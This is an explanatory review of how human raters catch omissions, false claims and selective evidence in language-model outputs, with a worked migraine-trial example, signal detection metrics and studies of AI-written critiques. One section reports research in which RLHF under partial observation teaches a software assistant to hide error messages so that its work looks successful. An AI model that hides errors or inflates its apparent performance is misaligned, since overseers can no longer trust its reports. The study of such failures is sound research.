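# Helping human raters detect omissions and errors in language-model outputs

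## What raters judge, and how an accurate output can still mislead

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely partly on raters, people paid or asked to judge a model's output. Some ratings are used for evaluation, such as when a developer compares a new model with the last one or a hospital decides whether it can trust AI-written notes. Others are used in training and affect what the model writes later. Both uses depend on raters noticing what is wrong with an output, but raters sometimes accept false statements. They also sometimes accept outputs in which every statement is true but something the reader needed is missing.

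In the simplest form of the job, a rater approves or rejects an output, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply. A rater may also score a single output, say from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). More often, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raters compare two outputs for the same prompt on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", although training commonly keeps only which output the rater preferred.

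Raters can also list the flaws they find. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had the same group of workers list flaws in answers to factual questions and also compare answers. Listing the flaws in one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers in pairs, but the workers agreed with each other more about flaws than about which answer was better. When comparing answers, workers were supposed to weigh every error they could find but did not write the errors down, so a preference for answer A does not show which errors in A the worker had seen.

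Developers now hand much of this work to other models. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference at a dollar or more and that of an AI preference at less than a cent, but AI judgments have not fully replaced human ones. Cheap AI judges are also convenient to study, and some of the best-controlled studies of missed flaws tested only AI judges.

### Three summaries of one drug trial

Suppose that researchers give a new migraine drug to 400 patients. Attacks fall from an average of 10 a month to 7. Twelve per cent of the patients, 48 people, stop taking the drug because of side effects. Patients over 65 get no benefit. Three language models each sum up the trial report in a sentence:

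- "The drug halved the number of attacks."
- "Patients had 30% fewer attacks on the drug."
- "Among patients aged 65 and under, attacks fell by 40%."

The claim that attacks halved is an explicit error, a statement that is false or that the source does not support. The report shows attacks falling from 10 to 7, not to 5, so a rater can check the claim in seconds by looking up the two numbers.

The 30% figure is correct, but a patient who reads only that sentence does not learn that about one person in eight stopped taking the drug. Knowing this might have changed the patient's decision. An omission is information missing from the output that would change what a reader concludes or does.

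The sentence about younger patients is also true. (If 100 of the 400 patients were over 65 and stayed at 10 attacks a month, the other 300 must have gone from 10 to 6 for the overall average to be 7.) But it gives readers a better opinion of the drug than the whole trial supports, and a 70-year-old reader wouldn't learn that the drug did nothing for people that age. This is selective evidence, which is true evidence chosen so that the reader gets a false picture of the whole. It always involves leaving something out, but it also leaves the reader wrong about what the sentence describes, in this case the drug's benefit. The reader of the 30% sentence is right about the benefit but doesn't know about the downside.

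A rater who goes through the sentences and marks each one true or false will reject the halving and pass the other two.

### How a missed flaw gets rewarded

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Lambert describes three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's preferences between its outputs and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Then they train the first model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly.

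The usual link between scores and preferences is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The reward model is fitted only to the raters' choices, by finding the scores that make those choices most probable. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative on the screen.

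Suppose raters compare two summaries of the trial, one with the 30% and the side effects, the other with the 30% alone. Raters who have read the report would mostly prefer the fuller one. Raters who have not might find the short one cleaner and more encouraging. If they pick it 73% of the time, the reward model scores it a point higher, and training pushes the model towards leaving side effects out. This happens when the omission makes the summary look better. If raters only missed the omission and had no other reason to prefer either summary, they would split evenly, and training would not push the model either way on side effects.

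In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled RLHF mathematically for raters who see only part of what happened. The rater in their model forms a belief about the unseen part and compares outputs by their expected value under that belief. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater on average, which need not be the best behaviour. In their example, a software assistant hits an error while installing a program and redirects the error message to a place the user never sees. If raters treat a log without errors as a sign of success, the assistant learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues proved that when a model trained this way falls short of the best possible behaviour, it inflates the rater's estimate of its performance, sacrifices actual performance to make a good impression, or does both.

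The proof assumes a rater more rational than real people, so the problem could be worse in practice. It also concerns agents that act in an environment, so applying it to a summary whose rater has not read the source is an analogy, though a close one. Models can mislead raters without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) had already described the risk that models learn to produce outputs that look good to people but contain errors people systematically overlook. Lang and colleagues point to experiments from 2024 in which deceptive behaviour emerged when raters had limited time or a limited view.

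### With a source at hand, and without one

How hard an omission is to find depends a good deal on what the rater has besides the output. In the study by Wu and colleagues, workers had the passages the model was supposed to answer from. They could mark a false statement where it appeared in the answer, but they could apply "incomplete information" only to the answer as a whole, because the missing information wasn't there to mark. They could still locate the omission by marking the sentence in the passages that contained what was missing.

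A rater can check the 30% against one line of the trial report, but must read the whole report to check that nothing important is missing. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, describe the same imbalance in tools that summarize patients' records. A tool can link each claim to the note it came from, and a doctor can follow the link, though many do not bother. They see no equivalent for missing information. The only complete remedy is to review the full record, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

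Omissions are harder to detect when the rater has no source to compare the output with. For example, someone asks a chatbot what helps against migraine, and the answer recommends the new drug without mentioning its side effects. The rater must either already know about the side effects or search without knowing what to look for or when to stop. Catching an explicit error in the same answer also takes outside knowledge, but the rater can search for the claim itself.

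Many systems first search a large collection and give the model only what they find. Roberts and colleagues note that a fact can therefore go missing in either the search or the writing. If the search found the trial's main results but not the page on patients who dropped out, a rater who sees only what the search found will judge the 30% summary complete.

An answer written by an expert is not a safe substitute for the source either. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, and missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in the one collection for which they give a breakdown.

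### Absences that are not flaws

A summary leaves out nearly everything, including details no reader would miss, such as the colour of the tablets. Whether an absence counts as an omission depends on who is reading and why. A patient deciding about the drug needs the side effects, while a statistician who asked only for the size of the effect has a full answer in "30% fewer". In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model was asked where the flat iron cut of meat comes from and answered that it comes from the shoulder of the animal. They mark the answer as incomplete because it doesn't give the exact position, next to the heart of the shoulder clod and under the shoulder blade. That detail might matter to a butcher, but most people who ask would do nothing differently if they had it.

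Length also matters, because a sentence about the trial cannot include as much as a page can. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their test, which checks whether each fact from a consultation appears in the note, is stricter than good medical documentation requires, because a concise note can rightly leave facts out.

Raters also judge how severe an error is. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a two-month outpatient pilot in which physicians sorted the errors in AI-written notes into four types, including accidental omissions, and graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do a patient if left uncorrected. Such grades need written rules. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the same details without written rules, agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.18. With a written rubric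 it was 0.66, although the pair of models and the set of details had also changed. Two clinicians who later applied the rubric to other findings matched the existing grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

An omission can matter even when experts often leave out the same item. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) found six omissions in 50 AI-written drafts and compared them with notes that six emergency physicians had written for the same cases without AI help. The same item was missing from 21 of the 36 unassisted notes, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the items mattered little. They may be right, but physicians in a hurry can also forget the same important item, and a rating procedure that uses their habits as the standard would never count that omission.

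### Why an absence may be harder to notice

A rater who reads a false statement can stop at a word like "halved" and ask whether it is true. When an output leaves out the side effects, nothing in it prompts the rater to check, because an omission, as Fox and colleagues put it, "leaves no text to point at". It is plausible that raters therefore miss omissions more often than explicit errors, but this hypothesis needs testing.

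Psychology offers some support. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that people rarely perceive an absence directly. They infer it from not having noticed the object and believing they would have noticed it if it were there. In experiments with faint images, people are slower and less confident when they decide that something is absent than when they decide that it is present. The inference gets easier as the expectation gets more precise. For example, anyone who knows the alphabet sees at once that J is missing between I and K. By the same reasoning, a rater who has read hundreds of trial reports and expects a line on dropouts should notice when it is missing, while a rater with only a vague idea of what such a summary contains should not.

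People may also never ask what is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave some of their 1,261 participants only about half of the relevant information. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, they argue that people seldom consider what they might be missing and so assume that what they have is enough. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, consumers also tend to go by the information in front of them, though a cue that something may be missing helps. Roberts and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians, all of whom raised invented facts as a worry about AI tools. None had thought seriously about missing facts until the interviewer asked, and then all agreed that these were a significant concern.

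None of this work measured raters looking for flaws in a model's output. The sharpest contrasts come from AI judges. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), AI reviewers with no extra help caught 71–86% of wrong items added to an answer key but only 10–15% of deletions. That result may not carry over to people, because the cause may lie in how the models work. Fox and colleagues cite earlier research that traces the weakness to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates pieces of text to one another, because a gap contains no text to attend to. They also cite a study in which physicians caught omissions in AI-drafted messages about as often as objective errors. Perhaps the physicians had precise expectations of what such a message should contain, or perhaps the hypothesis is wrong for people or holds only for raters outside their own field.

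### Following an aid when it is wrong

A rater who misses flaws might do better with help, such as a comment by another AI or a highlighted passage from the source. But the help can be wrong, and over-reliance means following it anyway and doing worse than without it. Suppose a rater is about to reject the summary in which attacks halved, but approves it after reading an AI comment that the figures match the report. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as this kind of switch, in which a person abandons a correct first decision to follow wrong advice. To measure it this way, researchers have to record the rater's decision before she sees the advice.

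Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behavior, not a feeling. Trust can lead to it, but so can a wish to save time, and a rater who distrusts an aid may still accept its advice at the end of a long shift. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice.

Raters can over-rely on an AI comment that is accurate but incomplete, and this is easy to overlook. If the comment on the 30% summary correctly confirms the figure but doesn't mention side effects, a rater may take it as a sign that somebody has checked the summary and found it sound. Without the comment, she might have opened the report herself.

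*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that people who accept everything a good system suggests will perform well without distinguishing its good advice from its bad. If an aid is right nine times in ten, a rater who always agrees with it is also right nine times in ten, and only the cases where the aid is wrong show whether she was still judging the output herself.

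## Measuring what raters miss: planted errors, planted omissions and clean copies

Counting the flaws that raters miss requires a record of all the flaws present. In the outpatient pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed 356 AI-written notes from their own clinics and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them and invented information in 11.5%. The 18% covers only the notes in which physicians noticed an omission. It would be the same if 18% of the notes had omissions and the physicians noticed them in every case, or if 54% had omissions and the physicians noticed them in a third of those notes.

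Researchers measure what raters miss by planting errors or omissions in outputs and checking whether raters find them. The detection rate is the share of planted flaws, or of flawed outputs, that raters find. Raters also see clean copies, which are the same outputs without the planted flaws, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean copies that they mark as flawed. Both rates are necessary because a rater who marks every output as flawed has a perfect detection rate.

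### Listing what belongs in the output, then planting one flaw

The procedure starts with a list, written from the source alone, of what the output must contain. For a short patient summary of the invented migraine trial, the list might have three items: the fall in attacks, the share of patients who stopped because of side effects, and the result for patients over 65. A clean copy contains all three:

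"Patients on the drug had 30% fewer attacks. About one in eight stopped taking it because of side effects. Patients over 65 got no benefit."

Whoever writes the list should not see the output first, since a list based on the output will have the same gaps. Roberts and colleagues describe a similar practice for AI-written summaries, in which an evaluator lists the small pieces of information, or "nuggets", that a perfect output would contain, and an assessor marks which are present. People will disagree about what belongs on the list. In document search, according to Roberts and colleagues, replacing the person who judges relevance changes the scores of search systems but has little effect on their ranking. Similarly, a comparison between two aids may change little if someone else writes the list, though a single detection rate would still depend on who wrote it.

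The researcher makes three flawed versions of the clean summary. Changing 30% to 50% plants an explicit error, and deleting the sentence on side effects plants an omission. The researcher plants selective evidence with two edits that together create one false picture, replacing the 30% with the 40% fall among patients aged 65 and under and deleting the last sentence.

Each version should have only one flaw. If a summary has both the wrong percentage and the missing side effects, and the rater rejects it, nobody can tell which flaw she noticed. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* describes a set of 256 radiology reports with four variants of each, and each variant has one type of error. Using the same reports for every type ensures that no type seems easier to detect just because it was planted in easier reports. But that study tested only AI models, and none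 of its four types was an omission.

The alternative is to plant several flaws and have raters list what they find. For *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a radiology resident put errors into 100 reports, and board-certified radiologists rechecked each error and kept or removed it by consensus. That left 397 errors, with a median of four per report. Planting several flaws in a report yields more data per hour of reading, but a rater who has found one may stop looking, or may become suspicious and look harder. The set had only 20 clean reports. A rater who wrongly flags one clean report in ten has a 12% chance of flagging none of 20, and would then appear never to raise false alarms.

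### Why a fact is hard to remove

A researcher can verify a planted error by looking at the changed words, but she must check the whole output to verify an omission, because the deleted fact may appear elsewhere. For example, if a longer version of the migraine summary ended with "Doctors should watch for the dizziness that made some patients stop," deleting the earlier sentence on side effects would remove the number but leave the warning about dizziness.

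Fox and colleagues ran into this problem repeatedly while building their benchmark, a set of 500 clinical notes with one planted flaw each. The 98 clinicians' notes already mentioned could not serve as the answer key, because they averaged 10.7 material discrepancies with their transcripts in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. A single AI model counted these discrepancies under a strict rule, and the notes in the first collection are short on purpose, so a clinician might well object to fewer. But even a fraction of that number would spoil an answer key, because a rater who relied on such a note would mark correct statements as errors and would not look for the facts it left out.

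They therefore built the key from the transcripts. An AI model listed the facts that a complete note should contain, each with a supporting quotation. Three further AI checks looked for facts the transcript did not support, for trivia and missing essentials, and for information that could only have come from elsewhere. The team tested the method on 27 consultations they had written themselves, along with lists of the facts. Without seeing those lists, the model recovered 646 of their 650 facts. Across the 30 consultations the team had written, it also found 13 core facts missing from the human lists, mostly safety advice and symptoms the patient had denied.

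The model's lists had 42 facts per consultation, against 24 in the human ones. More missing facts count as omissions when the list is longer, so Fox and colleagues planted flaws mainly in facts without which a competent clinician would consider the note deficient. They then had a model repair the clinicians' notes until the notes matched the lists. After repair, 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check.

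The team next looked for every mention of each fact. Of 1,791 facts in the repaired notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. Among critical details that a note-taker could plausibly get wrong, just over half did. The team then tried to remove 126 facts completely, and 55 of the attempts (44%) failed verification, some for more than one reason. In 29 of the 55, the fact was still there in some form, and in 28 the note no longer read naturally. Some deletions also removed another fact or cut text that had never stated the target. Some of the failures came from targets that bundled several facts, such as a patient's whole surgical and medical history, which researchers can avoid by choosing single statements.

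A planted omission can fail if the note still contains traces of the deleted fact or shows signs of the edit. In an earlier round, a check rejected one deletion because the note still read "No clinical signs of pulmonary oedema today". In another note, removing a clause about vomiting left the fragment "onset Sunday evening.; nausea settling.", which Fox and colleagues tidied before use. The stray punctuation would have given raters a clue that a real omission does not provide. When the AI checker had the transcript as well as the note, it rejected good deletions because the fact still appeared in the transcript, so the team gave it only the note.

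They kept some partial removals on purpose and sorted all the omissions by how much of the fact remained. Of the 293 omissions they used for evaluation, 150 left no trace of the fact, 86 left a fragment and 57 left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. A human study needs the same distinction, because a rater who accepts a note that still contains the fact has made a smaller mistake than one who accepts a note without it, and perhaps no mistake at all. But the restatement was usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look.

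Mapping the facts, making the newer deletions and verifying them cost about $197 in AI calls and yielded 185 usable omissions, or roughly a dollar each, not counting the fact lists and the severity grades. That is cheap compared with the raters' time. The benchmark also has weaknesses to avoid when planting flaws for human raters. AI models produced nearly everything except the transcripts, and no independent clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions are failures of documentation. All the added or altered statements came from an earlier build, while most of the omissions were new, so comparing the two kinds of flaw partly means comparing two ways of making them. AI judges did little better than chance on the omissions and far better on the errors, so Fox and colleagues had to check whether the gap persisted in the newer omissions alone, and it did. Making both kinds of flaw from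 the same outputs by the same method would make that check unnecessary.

### Clean copies, severity grades and who rates what

The clean and flawed copies should differ only in the planted flaw. If a clumsy model wrote the flawed summaries and a fluent one wrote the clean ones, raters could score well by flagging clumsy prose. Each rater should also see only one version of any output, because someone who has read the migraine summary with its sentence on side effects will notice when the sentence is gone. In real work, raters don't see the complete version first.

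A copy is called clean because it has none of the flaws on the researcher's list, but a stricter list might include flaws that it does have. Fox and colleagues report that in a companion census of notes from three commercial products, the share of notes with something reportable ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict the standard was. Some false alarms will therefore be real flaws that the researcher did not know about, and somebody should read each false alarm before counting it against the raters. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, did this for alarms raised by an AI model on 800 real reports. Senior radiologists judged 90 of the model's 207 alarms to be false, but 17 of the 90 pointed to changes that could have improved the report.

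Severity needs a grade because detection rates treat all flaws alike. A group of raters who find every wrong date and miss every missing allergy could score the same as a group who do the reverse. The rubric that Fox and colleagues wrote applies four tests in order:

1. Would a competent clinician plausibly do something different because of this flaw? If so, it is critical.
2. Does it remove a safety net or create a hidden risk, such as an unrecorded allergy? If so, it is also critical.
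3. Does it materially weaken the note as a record? Then it is supporting.
4. Anything else is peripheral.

A grader who is unsure between two grades chooses the lower one. By these tests, deleting the migraine drug's dropout rate would be critical for a patient deciding whether to take it, and deleting the colour of the tablets would be peripheral. Before the rubric existed, when the two AI graders disagreed, the same one usually gave the higher grade. It graded as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other graded as supporting.

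Raters differ from one another by more than most aids could change their performance, so aids have to be assigned at random. Shen and colleagues asked 12 radiologists to proofread 100 Chinese emergency radiology reports, half of them with planted errors. On average, the four senior radiologists found 81% of the errors, the four attending radiologists 68% and the four residents 45%. If a hospital had given a useless aid to the seniors and compared them with unaided residents, it would have measured a gain of 36 percentage points. The radiologists also differed in which errors they found. Cohen's kappa between pairs ranged from 0.02 to 0.66, so several people should rate each output, although one pass through the 100 reports took each radiologist between three and five and a half hours.

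### Counting detections and false alarms

Suppose a company tests an aid on 200 summaries: 50 with a planted error, 50 with a planted omission and 100 clean copies. One group of raters works without the aid, and another rates the same summaries with it.

| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors flagged (of 50) | 30 (60%) | 42 (84%) |
| Planted omissions flagged (of 50) | 15 (30%) | 17 (34%) |
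| Clean copies flagged (of 100) | 10 (10%) | 18 (18%) |
| Errors: detection minus false alarms | 50 points | 66 points |
| Omissions: detection minus false alarms | 20 points | 16 points |
| d′ for errors | 1.53 | 1.91 |
| d′ for omissions | 0.76 | 0.50 |

If the company pools the two kinds of flaw, it will miss that the aid doesn't help with omissions. Pooled detection rises from 45% to 59%, but nearly all of the gain is on errors. Raters with the aid flag more summaries of every kind, including two more omissions and eight more clean copies. The gap between detection and false alarms for omissions therefore shrinks from 20 points to 16, which means raters have become slightly worse at telling summaries with omissions from clean copies.

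The remaining flawed outputs are the ones that raters accept. Their share is the false approval rate, which for omissions is 70% without the aid and 66% with it. (Some papers call this the false positive rate, because they count an approval as the positive result.)

A rater may also flag a flawed summary for the wrong reason. If raters flag 10% of summaries that have nothing wrong with them, they probably caught some of the 15 omissions by luck, and about 11 would be a fairer count. The same correction lowers the aided group's count from 17 to about 10. Asking raters to name the flaw makes the correction unnecessary. It also lets the company measure the rates of false error reports and false omission reports separately, whereas the table has to use one false-alarm rate for both.

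False alarms matter more in ordinary use than in the test, because most outputs are sound. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 summaries have an omission and the other 950 are sound. Raters without the aid would flag 15 of the 50 and 95 of the sound ones. With the aid they would flag 17 and 171, so the company would catch two more omissions but get 76 more false alarms. For the model that Shen and colleagues tested, 91.5% of flags were correct when half the reports had planted errors, but only 56.5% were correct on the 800 real reports.

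### What d′ measures

Subtracting the false-alarm rate is a rough correction, because a rater can raise both rates just by becoming more suspicious. Signal detection theory separates how suspicious a rater is from how well she can tell flawed outputs from sound ones. It assumes that every output gives the rater some degree of suspicion, and that she flags those that exceed her threshold. It also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for sound outputs, and a curve of the same width, shifted towards more suspicion, for flawed ones.

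The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means that raters flag flawed and clean outputs equally often. For omissions, d′ is z(0.30) − z(0.10) = −0.524 + 1.282, or about 0.76, without the aid and z(0.34) − z(0.18) = −0.412 + 0.915, or about 0.50, with it. Pooling errors and omissions gives a d′ of 1.16 without the aid and 1.14 with it, because the gain on errors and the loss on omissions nearly cancel.

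The theory also predicts that if the unaided raters had lowered their threshold until they also flagged 18% of clean copies, they would have caught about 44% of the omissions (22 of 50), compared with 17 in the aided group. They would have caught about 37 of the 50 errors, so greater suspicion alone would explain all but about five of the 12 extra errors the aided group caught. A company that wanted to catch more omissions could have told its raters to be stricter instead of paying for the aid.

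The same model gives a rough forecast for raters who compare two outputs, as they commonly do in RLHF. A rater who sees the clean copy next to the flawed one should prefer the clean copy with a probability equal to the share of a standard bell curve below d′/√2. For omissions, that is about 70% without the aid and 64% with it. Real raters may do better because they can read the omitted fact in the clean copy, although they might still prefer the shorter summary.

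Two hundred summaries are too few to show whether these changes in d′ are real. If each judgment is treated as independent, the fall of 0.25 for omissions has a standard error of about 0.35, so chance could easily produce it. The rise of 0.37 for errors is about one standard error. The company would need more than seven times as many summaries for the same fall to reach two standard errors, and more again because judgments by one rater resemble each other. If raters flag all of the flawed outputs or none of the clean ones, z is infinite, and the usual remedy is to add half a flag to each count and one output to each total. The equal bell curves are also an assumption. If raters notice some omissions at once and have no suspicion about the rest, a single d′ describes them badly, and the two raw rates should appear beside it.

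### How much people miss without help

Fox and colleagues collected results from earlier published studies, in which detection rates for people working without an aid ranged from about 25% to 92%. They attribute the spread to the difficulty of the task and to whether readers had the source document.

The lowest detection rates come from Biro and colleagues (2025), who planted flaws in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and asked physicians to review the drafts. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians worked without the source document and caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

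Radiologists proofreading reports did much better. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the 12 readers' detection rates ranged from 36% for one resident to 94% for one senior radiologist. Each reader raised only two to eight false alarms over the 100 reports. Shen and colleagues divided the false alarms by all the reports, including the flawed ones, so their figures don't allow an exact calculation of d′. An earlier study of 200 radiology reports by Gertz and colleagues, summarized in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, found detection rates of 89.3% among senior radiologists and 80.0% among attendings and residents. Both studies mixed omissions with mistakes such as misspellings and confusions of left and right.

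Planted flaws may exaggerate how much people catch. Shen and colleagues warn that their detection rates come from a test with unusually many errors. They also tested a second set of reports, whose 50 flawed reports had failed quality control at two other hospitals and contained 60 errors. A resident found 61.7% of those errors and an attending radiologist found 71.7%, roughly in line with readers of the same rank who read the reports with planted errors. This is only mildly reassuring, because the second set had just one reader at each rank. The readers also still knew they were looking for errors, and half of the reports contained some.

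Natural flaws can also give a detection rate if someone else audits the outputs first. Song and colleagues' audit of discharge drafts found one invented item in addition to the six omissions. The draft mentioned a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. When the six emergency physicians edited the drafts, all but the least experienced removed this error. Song and colleagues did not check whether the physicians corrected the omissions, so the study has a detection rate for explicit errors, based on a single error, but none for omissions.

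### Whether people find omissions harder

Many people who study AI-written notes think so. *For the record*, a review of speech-based note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, takes this view, and the experiments with faint images that Mazor discusses make it plausible. But neither work compares how often raters catch omissions versus errors in a model's output.

The two human comparisons that do exist show almost no difference. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught the two kinds about equally often. In the detailed results from Shen and colleagues, the 12 radiologists together found 89 of 144 omissions, or 62%, and 60 of 96 wrongly inserted or substituted words, or 63%. (The study's abstract gives one resident 25% on omissions, but the detailed results give that resident five of 12, or 42%.)

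The radiology result is weaker evidence than it looks, because most raters of AI summaries face a different kind of omission. Shen and colleagues counted a dropped word as an omission even when dropping it made the sentence false, as when "no fracture" became "fracture". In another of their examples, the findings describe fluid in the sinuses but the conclusion calls the study normal. A careful reader can catch that by comparing the two sections. If both had left out the fluid, a reader could not have detected the omission from the report alone.

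There were also only 12 different omissions and eight different insertions, so one omission that everyone found instead of no one would move the detection rate for omissions by eight points. The residents found 44% of the omissions and 41% of the insertions, while the senior radiologists found 75% and 88%. The seniors were far better at both, but only they found noticeably more of one kind than the other. This result is tentative, but it doesn't fit the idea that experts notice omissions because they know what to expect. If that were the reason, the difference between the two kinds should be largest among beginners.

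Several well-known tests contain no omissions, so they cannot measure how well raters detect them. Fox and colleagues note that all five types of error in MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians, are substitutions. Outside medicine, OpenAI asked people in 2022 to check deliberately misleading summaries. Without help, they found the intended flaw 27% of the time, but that figure does not separate omissions from errors.

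The claim that people find omissions harder to detect than errors is therefore unproven, and it is almost untested for omissions that leave no trace in the output. A direct test would use the same fact for both kinds of flaw and give every rater the trial report. One group would read a summary falsely stating that one migraine patient in eighty stopped taking the drug, a second would read a summary that didn't mention patients stopping, and a third would read the clean copy. A difference in detection then couldn't be due to one fact being more important or easier to look up than another.

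## Giving raters critiques written by an AI

A rater who reads "Patients had 30% fewer attacks on the drug" has to think of side effects before she can notice that they are missing. With a critique, a short comment that points to one flaw in an output, she can skip that step. If the critique reads "The summary doesn't mention that 12% of patients stopped taking the drug because of side effects," she only has to look up the number and decide whether a patient would need it.

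Checking a critique should be easier than finding the flaw, and for AI models it is. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16% of the questions correctly but agreed with a far stronger model's verdict on 95% of critiques. This advantage applies only to flaws that a critique mentions. If the critiques cover the summary's style but not the side effects, the rater still has to think of side effects herself.

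### How a critic model is trained

A critic model is a language model trained or prompted to write critiques. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one to imitate human critiques in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the OpenAI study behind the 27% detection rate in the previous section. Raters read a passage and some model-written summaries of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, then wrote critiques that each described a single flaw. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The model learned to write such critiques from about 15,000 examples. Raters also judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful. The model learned from about 42,000 of these judgments to give each critique a helpfulness score, which is its estimate of the probability that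 a rater would call the critique helpful.

Training a model to imitate critiques teaches it what critiques look like but does not reward it for being right. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model trained only by imitation to check its own answers marked 4% of them as wrong, when 27% were wrong. Adding a reward for correct verdicts made it much better at detecting errors.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, also from OpenAI, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic for computer code built on a GPT-4 model:

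1. Raters insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT wrote and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the altered code.
3. The rater who inserted the bug scores each critique on whether it mentions that bug, whether it misses other serious problems, whether it contains trivial or invented ones, and how good it is overall.
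4. A reward model learns to predict the overall scores.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The rater knows the inserted bug is real, so she can tell when a critique has missed it. On unaltered code, raters agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse.

But a critic trained this way mostly learns the flaws that people thought to insert. McAleese and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, CriticGPT tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. By the same logic, a critic trained on summaries with planted false statements could learn to ignore missing caveats. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with self-correction, where practice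 on inserted errors helped little with the errors the models made on their own.

Reinforcement learning can also train a critic without raters. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic when a second model produced better code by following its critique. This is practical for code because programs can be tested automatically, but there is no such test for whether a summary leaves out something a patient needs.

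People can supply that judgment if the procedure makes them look for gaps. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained experts wrote critiques of AI-written video captions, saying what was wrong or missing and how to fix it. Beforehand, the experts labelled features that are easy to overlook, such as camera shake. A model rewrote the caption from the critique, and the expert revised the critique until the caption was fully accurate. If the expert forgot to mention camera shake, the new caption would still omit it, and she would have another chance to notice. Cen and colleagues used the results to train models to write captions and critiques. Developers could collect training data on omissions in text summaries in much the same way.

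### The 2022 test on summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran the first large test of whether AI-written critiques help people. They used summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. The model wrote some of the summaries, people wrote others as well as they could, and the same people wrote a third set meant to mislead. In each misleading summary, the writer planted a serious flaw that would be hard to spot and wrote down what it was.

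Other raters then listed all the flaws they could find. Half worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by helpfulness score, with the scores visible. Those shown critiques could click "use" to copy one into their own list and edit it there. All the raters had unlimited time and were told to take long enough to find every possible flaw in at least nine out of ten summaries.

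Raters with the critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took about as long, apart from the time needed to write more. The detailed results for two of the three kinds of summary were:

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which raters found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
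| Valid flaws listed per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The rise from 27% to 45% is the most convincing result, because the raters did not know the intended flaw and the person who wrote it checked whether they had found it. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the difference is about 2.5 times its own standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. But raters who were given critiques still missed more than half of the intended flaws.

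Raters listed more flaws when they had critiques, and the share that were valid hardly changed, so they listed more invalid flaws too. By the table's figures, they listed about 39 invalid flaws per 100 misleading summaries with critiques and about 23 without. Whether the 34 additional valid flaws justify the additional invalid ones depends on how the lists are used. An editor can discard an invalid flaw in seconds, but a rating used in training would penalize the model for it.

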